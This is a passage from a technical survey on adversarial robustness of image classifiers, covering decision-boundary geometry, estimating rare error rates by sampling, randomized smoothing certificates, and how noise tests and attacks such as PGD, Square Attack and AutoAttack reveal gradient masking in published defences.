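Neither theorem of Franceschi and colleagues covers a missing channel, because the covariance theorem assumes noise that averages to zero and the L1 model assumes a random draw from a symmetric set. When a channel is zeroed, the weighted changes to its pixels may or may not cancel. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, zeroing one channel is a change of L2 length 16. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude. If their signs within that channel are random, most of the weighted changes cancel, and the image typically moves about 0.29 towards or away from the boundary, the same as for a random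 direction of length 16. If the channel's weights all have the same sign, nothing cancels and the image moves 9.2, which is 32 times as far.

The pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard shows that the √d law can fail when every pixel changes by the same amount. Darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by a small amount a brings the image to the decision boundary. On a 50 by 50 image, a is 0.002 and the total length of the change is 0.1. The classifier weights all pixels equally, so an attacker would also choose a uniform change in brightness.

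The formula also shows exactly when losing a channel causes an error. The score is b plus one contribution from each channel, so the prediction stays correct if the sum of b and the remaining contributions still has the right sign. Suppose that b = 0 and that red, green and blue each contribute +1. Removing any one of them leaves a score of 2 and causes no error, even though the perturbation is long. Now suppose that the model compares colours, with red contributing +10 and green −9.5, for a score of 0.5. Removing red leaves −9.5, a confident error, while removing green leaves +10 and makes the model more confident in the correct label.

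Filling the channel with its own average instead of zero removes the part of the effect that comes from the channel's overall brightness. The remaining effect comes only from the match between the weights and the detail in the picture. Average filling would have no effect on a model that relies on overall brightness, such as the pixel-adding classifier.

### Where the flat boundary fails

Fawzi and colleagues already noted that the border of the correct region has a sharp corner where the regions of three classes meet, even if the boundary between each pair of classes is flat. Their condition therefore applies to pairs of classes. In two-dimensional slices through networks, they saw low curvature except at such corners. But each slice contained a random direction, so the slices could not show how the boundary bends along the directions that attacks use.

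Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured those directions in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly along the series. In an ordinarily trained network, a perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions reduced accuracy to 0%. An adversarially trained network kept an accuracy between 65% and 87%.

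Exactly flat boundaries could not produce this result. A model with ten classes has nine boundaries around the correct region. If all nine were flat, a search of this kind could find at most nine directions, because a tenth would run parallel to every boundary and never reach an error. The other 41 directions must come from curvature. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found more of it in subspaces made of attack directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. They also say that their method corrects inaccuracies in earlier curvature estimates.

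The √(d/m) law concerns random subspaces, where the curvature was lower, so these measurements don't contradict it. But they do suggest a correction to the half-space formula. Noise moves the image a long way sideways, in all directions about equally, so the correction depends on the average curvature H over all directions. If H is negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image on average, noise makes the boundary appear farther away by about |H|σ²d/2. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, an average curvature of −0.015, about that of a sphere with a radius of 66, would add 0.23 to the apparent distance, as much as the entire distance the formula gives for a 1% error rate. Paiton and colleagues found that the average tended to be negative in ordinarily trained networks, which would put the nearest errors closer than noise tests suggest. However, the groups of images that Ford and colleagues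 plotted still lay near the line, so the effect was probably modest at the noise levels they used.

Random errors can also be far more common than they would be with a flat boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proves that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension if the noise is at most a fixed multiple of the attack's length. For noise up to ten times as long as the attack, the chance per draw under the normal approximation is about 1.5 in 100 million on CIFAR-10 and below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ on ImageNet. Yet among CIFAR-10 images on which an attack could fool the network, about 41% were misclassified at least once in 2,000 such draws. On ImageNet the shares were 2.5% and 1.4% for two networks.

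The attack may have missed the shortest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this would explain the result if the nearest errors were at about 60% of the distance the attack found. On ImageNet, they would have to be at about a ninth of the distance the attack found, so bending of the boundary, or errors of other kinds, is more likely to be part of the explanation. The same paper describes a case in which the gap between noise and attacks disappears. If the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random noise keeps a constant chance of causing an error.

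Some theoretical work examines whether high dimension alone makes nearby errors unavoidable. If data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to an error even when errors are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such results as a warning about geometry rather than a proof about real photographs, which probably occupy a much more structured set. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes between how much of the data lies within a given distance of an error and whether a particular procedure can reach that error using the information it gets from the model.

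*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class. If this set extends in very many dimensions, some part of it will lie near almost any input, including photographs of other things. Across a group of ImageNet networks, those with higher accuracy under L∞ attacks had class sets that were lower in dimension and lay farther from images of pure random noise. The networks also differed in design and training, so this correlation cannot show that the lower dimension caused the robustness. The distances were also measured from images of pure noise, whereas noise tests and the half-space formula concern noise added to a photograph.

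## Sampling: what many random draws can establish

The half-space formula turns an error rate in noise into a distance, but a tester can only estimate that error rate. The tester draws N noisy inputs, counts the k errors among them and reports k/N. How much this estimate establishes depends mostly on N and on how rare the errors are.

### Confidence intervals for an error rate

Writing p̂ for k/N, the usual 95% confidence interval is

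p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

With 100 errors in 10,000 draws, the estimated error rate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many draws.

This formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when errors are very rare. If no errors are observed, the interval has zero width, which would imply that 50 error-free draws prove the model perfect. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends exact intervals for this reason. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every error rate that makes the observed count reasonably likely.

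If the true error rate is μ, then N independent draws are all correct with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ. This probability drops below 5% once μ exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/N), so that value is the exact upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence, when N draws produce no errors. It is very nearly 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/N.

The draws must be independent. A hundred noisy copies of each of 100 images are not 10,000 independent trials of the model's average performance. Errors cluster on the hard images, so an interval computed from N = 10,000 would be too narrow. A bound on the average also gives little information about any single image. An average error rate of 0.0003 could mean that the model is always wrong on three images in 10,000.

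If a model correctly labels all 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, its error rate on such copies is at most 0.0003, with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 0.34 from the image. Raising this bound to 0.5 would take about 10 million draws without an error, and raising it to 1 would take about 4 × 10²³. If the boundary isn't flat, draws without errors don't guarantee any minimum distance.

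### Who is choosing the inputs

Carlini and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue for testing with attacks. Suppose one system never fails and another fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure of the second system, and a 95% chance would take about three billion. Random testing can therefore hardly tell the two apart, but a search for the worst case might find the difference quickly. If a powerful adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, Carlini and colleagues count that as strong evidence that chance will not cause one either. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. A successful attack shows that a failure exists, but not how often anyone will encounter it.

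When nobody is attacking a network, how often it fails may matter most. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training such a network to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, and it would probably be too large for anyone to prove it robust. To decide whether to put it on the road, the manufacturer still needs to know whether its failure rate is acceptably low. An attack that finds one error close to almost every image doesn't help much with this decision.

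Even a failure rate of one in a billion can be too high. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 950 million a year. If a model failed independently on one picture in a billion, a car in constant use would have about one failure a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have about 9,500. Whether that is tolerable depends on how a single failure affects the car.

Webb and colleagues accept that their measure, how common errors are, may be the wrong one against an effective adversary. The distance to the closest error may then matter more, and the errors may even lie in a set that random draws have zero probability of hitting.

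### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is also inefficient for estimating a very low error rate. To estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10%, a tester needs to see around 100 errors, which takes around 10¹¹ draws. Webb and colleagues adapted a more efficient method, adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

To measure how close a noisy input is to an error, Webb and colleagues subtract the model's score for the class it assigned to the clean input from its highest score for any other class. This difference, s, is negative while the label stays the same and reaches zero when the label changes.

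A typical run starts with 10,000 ordinary noise draws and ranks them by s. The program keeps the top 10% and uses the lowest s among them as the first threshold. It copies these points at random until it has 10,000 again, then moves each point by a random walk of up to 1,000 small steps, rejecting any step that would bring s below the threshold. The walk separates the copies and spreads them over the part of the noise distribution where s is above the threshold. The program then ranks the points again, sets a higher threshold and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero.

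Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If eight rounds pass and 40% of the points in the last set are errors, the estimated error rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁹. No step has to estimate a probability much below 0.1. If the model has no errors, the threshold never reaches zero, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen floor.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties for this network, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them have violating inputs and the other 328 have none. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Plain sampling missed 8 of them even with 10¹⁰ draws per property, which fits the 3/N rule, since that many draws without a violation still allow a violation rate as high as 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took about 3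 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On image networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work.

The estimates also showed a side effect of training for robustness. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as they trained it with a provable defence against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Its error rate fell for random perturbations of up to 0.2, but began to rise again for perturbations of up to 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data.

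Splitting uses the model's outputs to decide which points to keep, as a gradient-free attack does, but it estimates the same quantity as a noise baseline. Its weakness is that the copies stay close together if the random walk is too short, which can bias the estimate. Any error that splitting finds is real, but finding none does not give a bound as firm as 3/N. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, chose plain sampling over splitting because splitting appeared to lack formal guarantees.

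### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a scale that runs from average-case to worst-case robustness. For one image, their measure is

(E[ℓ(x + δ)^q])^(1/q),

where ℓ is the model's loss, δ is a random perturbation, E is the average over draws of δ, and q is at least 1. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit only the largest counts. Suppose the loss is 10 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. The measure is then about 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

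Plain sampling underestimates the measure at large q because it rarely draws the high-loss perturbations that contribute most to it. Rice and colleagues draw perturbations with probability proportional to ℓᵗ times their original probability, and raise t gradually from 0 to q. They estimate the measure as the geometric mean of the losses along the way. Their sampler follows the gradient of the loss with some randomness added, so it resembles an attack that also accounts for how probable each perturbation is.

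They tested CIFAR-10 networks on uniform perturbations within an L∞ budget of 0.03:

| Training | Average loss (q = 1) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ordinary network performs better on average, but the adversarially trained one already performs better at q = 10. Plain sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of only 1.22 for the ordinary network's value at q = 1,000.

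Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case. If the ordinary network's figures described a single image, perturbations with a loss near 18 would fill less than one part in 10⁵⁶⁰ of the allowed region. Such a small fraction is less strange in high dimensions. For example, shortening every side of a 3,072-dimensional box by a third leaves about one part in 10⁵⁴¹ of its volume.

A given q is hard for a user to interpret. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use a more interpretable tolerance, ρ, in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. An image passes if the model correctly labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its random perturbations, and the score, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of images that pass. They also propose a training method that minimises the average loss over the share ρ of random draws with the highest loss.

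For linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes, tolerating a small share of errors, ρ, provably makes robustness possible with almost no loss of accuracy in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half, but it does not shrink at ρ = 0. The reason is the √d law. If perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, 99% of them push the image less than about 0.04ε towards a flat boundary.

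Their CIFAR-10 experiments show that robustness to random perturbations can give little protection against an attacker. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new training method reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.6%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training and 82.3% for adversarial training with PGD. Under a PGD attack, the new method's accuracy was 0.7%, while the adversarially trained network's was 47.1%.

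ProbAcc is an estimate. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image to measure average accuracy. With 100 draws, an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if it has at most one error, so an image with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

The choice of which images to count can matter more than sampling error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on 229 models and concluded that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations. They count only images that the model classifies correctly when clean. Robey and colleagues' code includes other images too, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as a potential inconsistency. Under Robey and colleagues' published formula, however, an image that the model always gets wrong counts as a failure. The table shows ProbAcc(0.01) for four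 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.03. The last column, the product of the two before it, counts clean errors as failures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass rate, correctly classified images | Pass rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Worst share of random draws (Robey and colleagues' method) | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
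| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first in one column and last in the next because it keeps a larger share of its correct labels under noise but classifies fewer clean images correctly. With noise four times as wide, it was right on about 80% of noisy images, even with clean errors counted as failures. A network trained on Gaussian noise did equally well, while the one trained on uniform noise was right on about 66%.

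All these measures also depend on the noise distribution, which testers usually choose for convenience. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the most harmful distribution in a chosen family. A small network learns a mixture of normal distributions that causes as many errors as possible within an L∞ budget. With a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept its correct label on 95.3% of Gaussian perturbations and 76.3% of those from the learned distribution. It kept no correct labels under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

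In theory, this measure cannexceed the score for any single distribution in the family or fall below adversarial robustness. It equals adversarial robustness if the family includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation. But Wang and colleagues have to search for the most harmful distribution and may not find it. Letting the noise depend on the image should not make it less harmful, because the learned distribution could still ignore the image. Yet in one comparison the score rose from 73.3% for noise that ignored the image to 84.2% for noise that depended on it. The search therefore missed the minimum in the second case, so the reported values may be too high, as can robustness scores from attacks.

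### Randomized smoothing

Noise samples can give a guarantee against attacks if the developer changes the classifier. In randomized smoothing, the developer builds a new classifier g from a base model f. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to x. To estimate that label, the developer adds noise to many copies of x, runs f on each and takes the most common result.

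Cohen and colleagues certify the vote for an input as follows:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set (100,000) and count how often f returns the candidate. Reusing the first set would favour whichever label happened to be lucky in it.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of the candidate label. The Clopper–Pearson bound at confidence 1 − α is the α-quantile of a Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution, where k is the count.
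4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With confidence 1 − α, g gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance R of x. The proof assumes nothing about the base model f. Suppose an attacker moves x by δ. Among all base models that give the candidate label with probability p around x, that probability falls most for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The boundary of f may not be flat, but a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so any other shape is at least as safe.

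In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), Li, Wang and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind with a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues showed that their own guarantee cannot be improved if p is the only thing known about f.

The largest possible certificate comes from a unanimous vote. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, at 99.9% confidence p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.95. The table gives the radius for other numbers of unanimous draws.

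| Unanimous draws | Lower bound p | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.57.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier g, not the base model f. The base model may change its label after a far smaller perturbation, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys f on single inputs has no guarantee. At 95% confidence, the 10,000 clean draws at σ = 0.1 from earlier certify a radius of 0.34 for the vote, whatever the shape of the boundary. For the base model, the same radius holds only if the boundary is flat. Li and colleagues, whose method also adds noise at test time, note that other researchers had found training on Gaussian noise to be an ineffective defence by itself.

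The base model still has to classify very noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on Gaussian noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the vote was right on 67% of clean images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With the best σ for each radius, the certified share fell to 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label with only 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

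The radius is an L2 distance, and the L∞ budgets it covers are much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.95 covers any change of up to about 4.4/255 per value. On a 224×224 colour image, it covers changes of only about 0.6/255, less than one brightness step. Larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ and recovers some of the lost coverage.

Recent work keeps the basic procedure. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two-stage sampling and Clopper–Pearson bound to protect perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising altered copies of an image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to narrow the gap between the certified radius and the robustness that attacks measure. It also uses information about how quickly the classifier's outputs can change near the input, so it can certify a larger radius than p alone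 allows. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

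## Using noise to find attacks that have failed

Most robustness scores come from attacks such as PGD, without the kind of guarantee that randomized smoothing gives. If the attack fails, the score goes up. Random noise uses no gradient, so it can sometimes reveal that a gradient-based attack has failed.

### How gradients fail

PGD works only if the gradient points, at least roughly, towards inputs with a higher loss. Under gradient masking, there are still misclassified inputs close to the image, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this: its gradients can vanish or explode, be missing or wrong ("shattered"), or change at random.

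A gradient can vanish simply because the model is very confident. The usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i,

where the z values are the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the other probabilities round to 0, the gradient is exactly zero. PGD then stays at its starting point and the tester records the image as robust. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing a single label.

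In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a CIFAR-10 model from a published defence and divided its logits by a constant. The model's gradients had been almost all zero. The division didn't change the predicted labels, but it let PGD find many more errors. Without it, an improved version of PGD left the model with 79.7% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

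Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The designers' own attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by keeping the encoding when computing the model's output but using the slope of a smooth ramp when computing the gradient.

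Other defences make the gradient random. One ImageNet defence resizes each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it at a random position to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. A step that raises the loss for one combination may not raise it for another. The designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations and reported an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used a method called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

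"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that had no formal guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

### A random error inside the budget

If PGD finds no error within 8/255 of an image, but the model misclassifies a single random point from the same region, then PGD has failed on that image. This is true whatever the shape of the decision boundary and however the defence works, provided the model is deterministic. A randomised model may label the same point differently on each run, so the tester would have to check the point repeatedly.

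Athalye and colleagues list errors found by random sampling as one of five symptoms of masking, and suggest drawing 100,000 or more samples. The other four are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones, attacks with an unlimited budget that don't always succeed, and larger budgets that don't produce more errors.

Carlini and colleagues turned the sampling test into a procedure. For each image, the tester draws at least 10,000 random perturbations within the attack's budget, measured in the attack's norm. Salt-and-pepper noise can't test an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, because it changes most of the values it hits by far more than that. The random perturbations should succeed less often than the gradient-based attack.

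The tester should compare PGD with noise image by image, because the totals can hide PGD's failures. Suppose PGD causes errors on 60 of 100 images and noise on 5. If 3 of those 5 are among the 40 images the model still classified correctly under PGD, then PGD missed those 3 errors, and the model's robustness is at most 37%, not 40%. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack on each image before averaging over images, instead of averaging each attack separately and reporting the lowest average.

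They also describe a random search that measures the distance from an image to the model's errors. It starts with random points far from the image, where errors are easy to find, and after each error it accepts only errors that are strictly closer. They suggest trying this on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each, or tens of millions of model runs in total. If the search finds an error closer to an image than the gradient-based attack did, the attack needs fixing.

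Foolbox automates a simpler version. Its noise attacks run a line search for the weakest noise that changes the label, and its version of FGSM searches over the step size in the same way, so the tester can directly compare the distances the methods find for each image. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

### What a clean result is worth

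The tester learns very little when noise within the budget causes no model errors. Under the √d law, random directions are so much weaker than chosen ones that the test can detect only extreme failures.

Suppose a linear model has 3,072 input values and weights of equal size, and the noise moves every value up or down by the full 8/255. A test of 10,000 draws has at least a 95% chance of finding an error only if an attacker could cause one by changing each value by about 0.5/255 or less, a sixteenth of the budget. With 300,000 draws, that threshold rises to about 0.6/255. If the smallest successful change is 2/255, PGD could fail completely and the noise test would almost certainly find no error either.

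Carlini and colleagues place the 10,000-draw test among their checks for special cases and call the whole checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences probably pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that their symptoms might not cover every case of masking. Even so, later papers began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that a defence was sound.

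*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which shows none of the five symptoms. This method adds Gaussian noise inside a network, for instance to its weights, and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, then attacked both versions with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts. They repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise.

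| L∞ budget | No injected noise | Injected noise, ordinary PGD | Injected noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Injected noise appears to improve robustness by 5 to 10 points under ordinary PGD, but the network with noise does worse than the one without it when the attack averages gradients. Because all the networks had adversarial training, the masking exaggerated robustness that was partly real. Random points inside the budget would seldom have caused errors in any of them, so sampling had little chance of revealing that the gain was false. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the symptom list, and note that even this may miss some cases.

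### Noise far outside the budget

A tester can also apply noise much larger than the attack's budget, such as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. If the model misclassifies the noisy image, that doesn't show that the attack failed, because the image lies outside the region the attack searched.

Large noise can still cast doubt on a defence as a whole. If decision boundaries are roughly flat, moving them away from the images should greatly reduce errors in noise. By the half-space formula, doubling the distance to the nearest error cuts an error rate of 1% to about two in a million. If a defence's designers report much better accuracy under attack, but its accuracy in noise doesn't improve, the defence has probably not moved the boundary.

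Ford and colleagues tried this on published ImageNet defences, all of which change the picture before or as it enters the classifier:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds the brightness values to fewer levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Pixel deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones and then smooths the result.
- Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible.
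- Guided denoising uses a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations.
- Random resizing is the defence with 12,528 combinations described above.

They measured accuracy at a range of Gaussian noise levels, with ten trials at each. None of the six defences improved it. A model trained on Gaussian noise did much better, so improvement was possible. Other researchers had already broken all six defences. Athalye and colleagues broke bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and random resizing, and Athalye and Carlini broke the other two in a separate note.

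Ford and colleagues conclude that the designers could have discovered the problem by running this test themselves. That may be true of these six, but the experiment doesn't show how often the test would flag a defence that works. It included no successful ImageNet defence, because nobody had released a robust ImageNet model at the time.

Their own appendix contains a case in which the test gives the wrong answer. The adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues is robust to L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy was still 88.5% when Croce and Hein attacked it with their full set. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Under pepper noise at a rate of 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model. The model seems to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which erases small changes.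 Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 moves about a third of the values by more than 0.3 before clipping, so many of them may cross the threshold. Adversarial training usually does make CIFAR-10 models more accurate in noise, so the MNIST model may be unusual, but it shows that a poor result in noise justifies a closer look without proving masking.

A good result in noise proves even less. The network that Robey and colleagues trained to resist random perturbations resisted them very well but failed almost completely under PGD. For defences meant to improve robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing with Gaussian noise of increasing strength, but they warn designers not to train on the noise they plan to use in the test. A defence trained on Gaussian noise would do well in this test whether or not it stopped attacks.

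### Random search with feedback

A tester who suspects masking can do much better than independent draws by using the model's scores to decide which random changes to keep. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built the best-known attack of this type. In its L∞ form it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and raise or lower each colour in each stripe by the full budget, at random.
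2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a random sign for each colour.
3. Change the square so that every value in it sits at the upper or lower limit of the budget, according to that sign.
4. Keep the change if it reduces the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest other score. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule, until the label is wrong or the allowance of model runs is used up.

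On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every correctly classified image tested, after an average of 73 runs of the model. A noise test with 10,000 draws per image uses over a hundred times as many runs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels that each had an independent sign, the average rose to 401 runs.

The opening stripes are also drawn at random within the budget. On VGG-16, they caused errors on at least half of the images that the attack fooled, before any search began. Independent noise is therefore a poor choice even for a test that uses no feedback.

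The next table shows the results for models that mask their gradients. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that constrain the model's logits during training. The first row is the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues again, this time under an L2 budget it was not trained for.

| Model and budget | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained MNIST model, L2 budget 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 starts) | 2.4% |
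| Clean logit pairing, MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 starts) | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 starts) | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, L∞ 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 starts) | 7.2% |

An attack that avoids the gradient can still fail. On the model in the first row, two other attacks that use only scores, SignHunter and SimBA, left accuracies of 94.9% and 75.8%, both higher than a single run of PGD left. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that SignHunter searches only the corners of a small box inside the L2 region. Square Attack can fail when a model rounds its scores so that small changes never show, because it then can't distinguish a useful square from a useless one. Plain noise and attacks that use only the label don't have this problem.

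AutoAttack, the standard suite that Croce and Hein assembled, combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two of the three are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss built to resist masking. This loss divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. The third gradient-based attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

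Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, 35.8% under Square Attack and 0% under PGD with the new loss.

Their results also allow a check on a popular rule of thumb: if Square Attack does worse than PGD, the gradients must be sound. Their main table has 11 models for which the suite lowered the published accuracy by more than 10 points. Square Attack beat PGD with the usual loss on seven of them, which is the warning sign. On two others, PGD with the usual loss already brought accuracy below 10%, so the original evaluation had simply been weak. The last two are more troubling:

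| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, usual loss | Square Attack | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.6% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| B | 59.1% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

Both show the reassuring order, with Square Attack the weaker of the two, and yet PGD overstated their robustness by 22 and 30 points.

### Masking in recent work

Designers still rely on that order. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence doesn't mask gradients because more steps and larger budgets help the attack, and because Square Attack is the weakest attack in AutoAttack. The paper's results against the full AutoAttack suite are better evidence than either argument.

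*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes a similar case for a randomised defence, which kept 81.8% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The paper calls the opposite result, lower accuracy under Square Attack, "a canonical signature of gradient masking". But attacks without gradients tend to do badly on randomised models anyway, because random changes in the model's outputs hide the effect of each step. On one randomised model that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left 79% accuracy and the full suite left 10%, while the designers had reported 48%. Which attack leaves the lower accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about whether such a defence masks gradients. The 2026 paper's PGD tests with averaged gradients are more relevant, and they left 76.1% accuracy after 100 steps.

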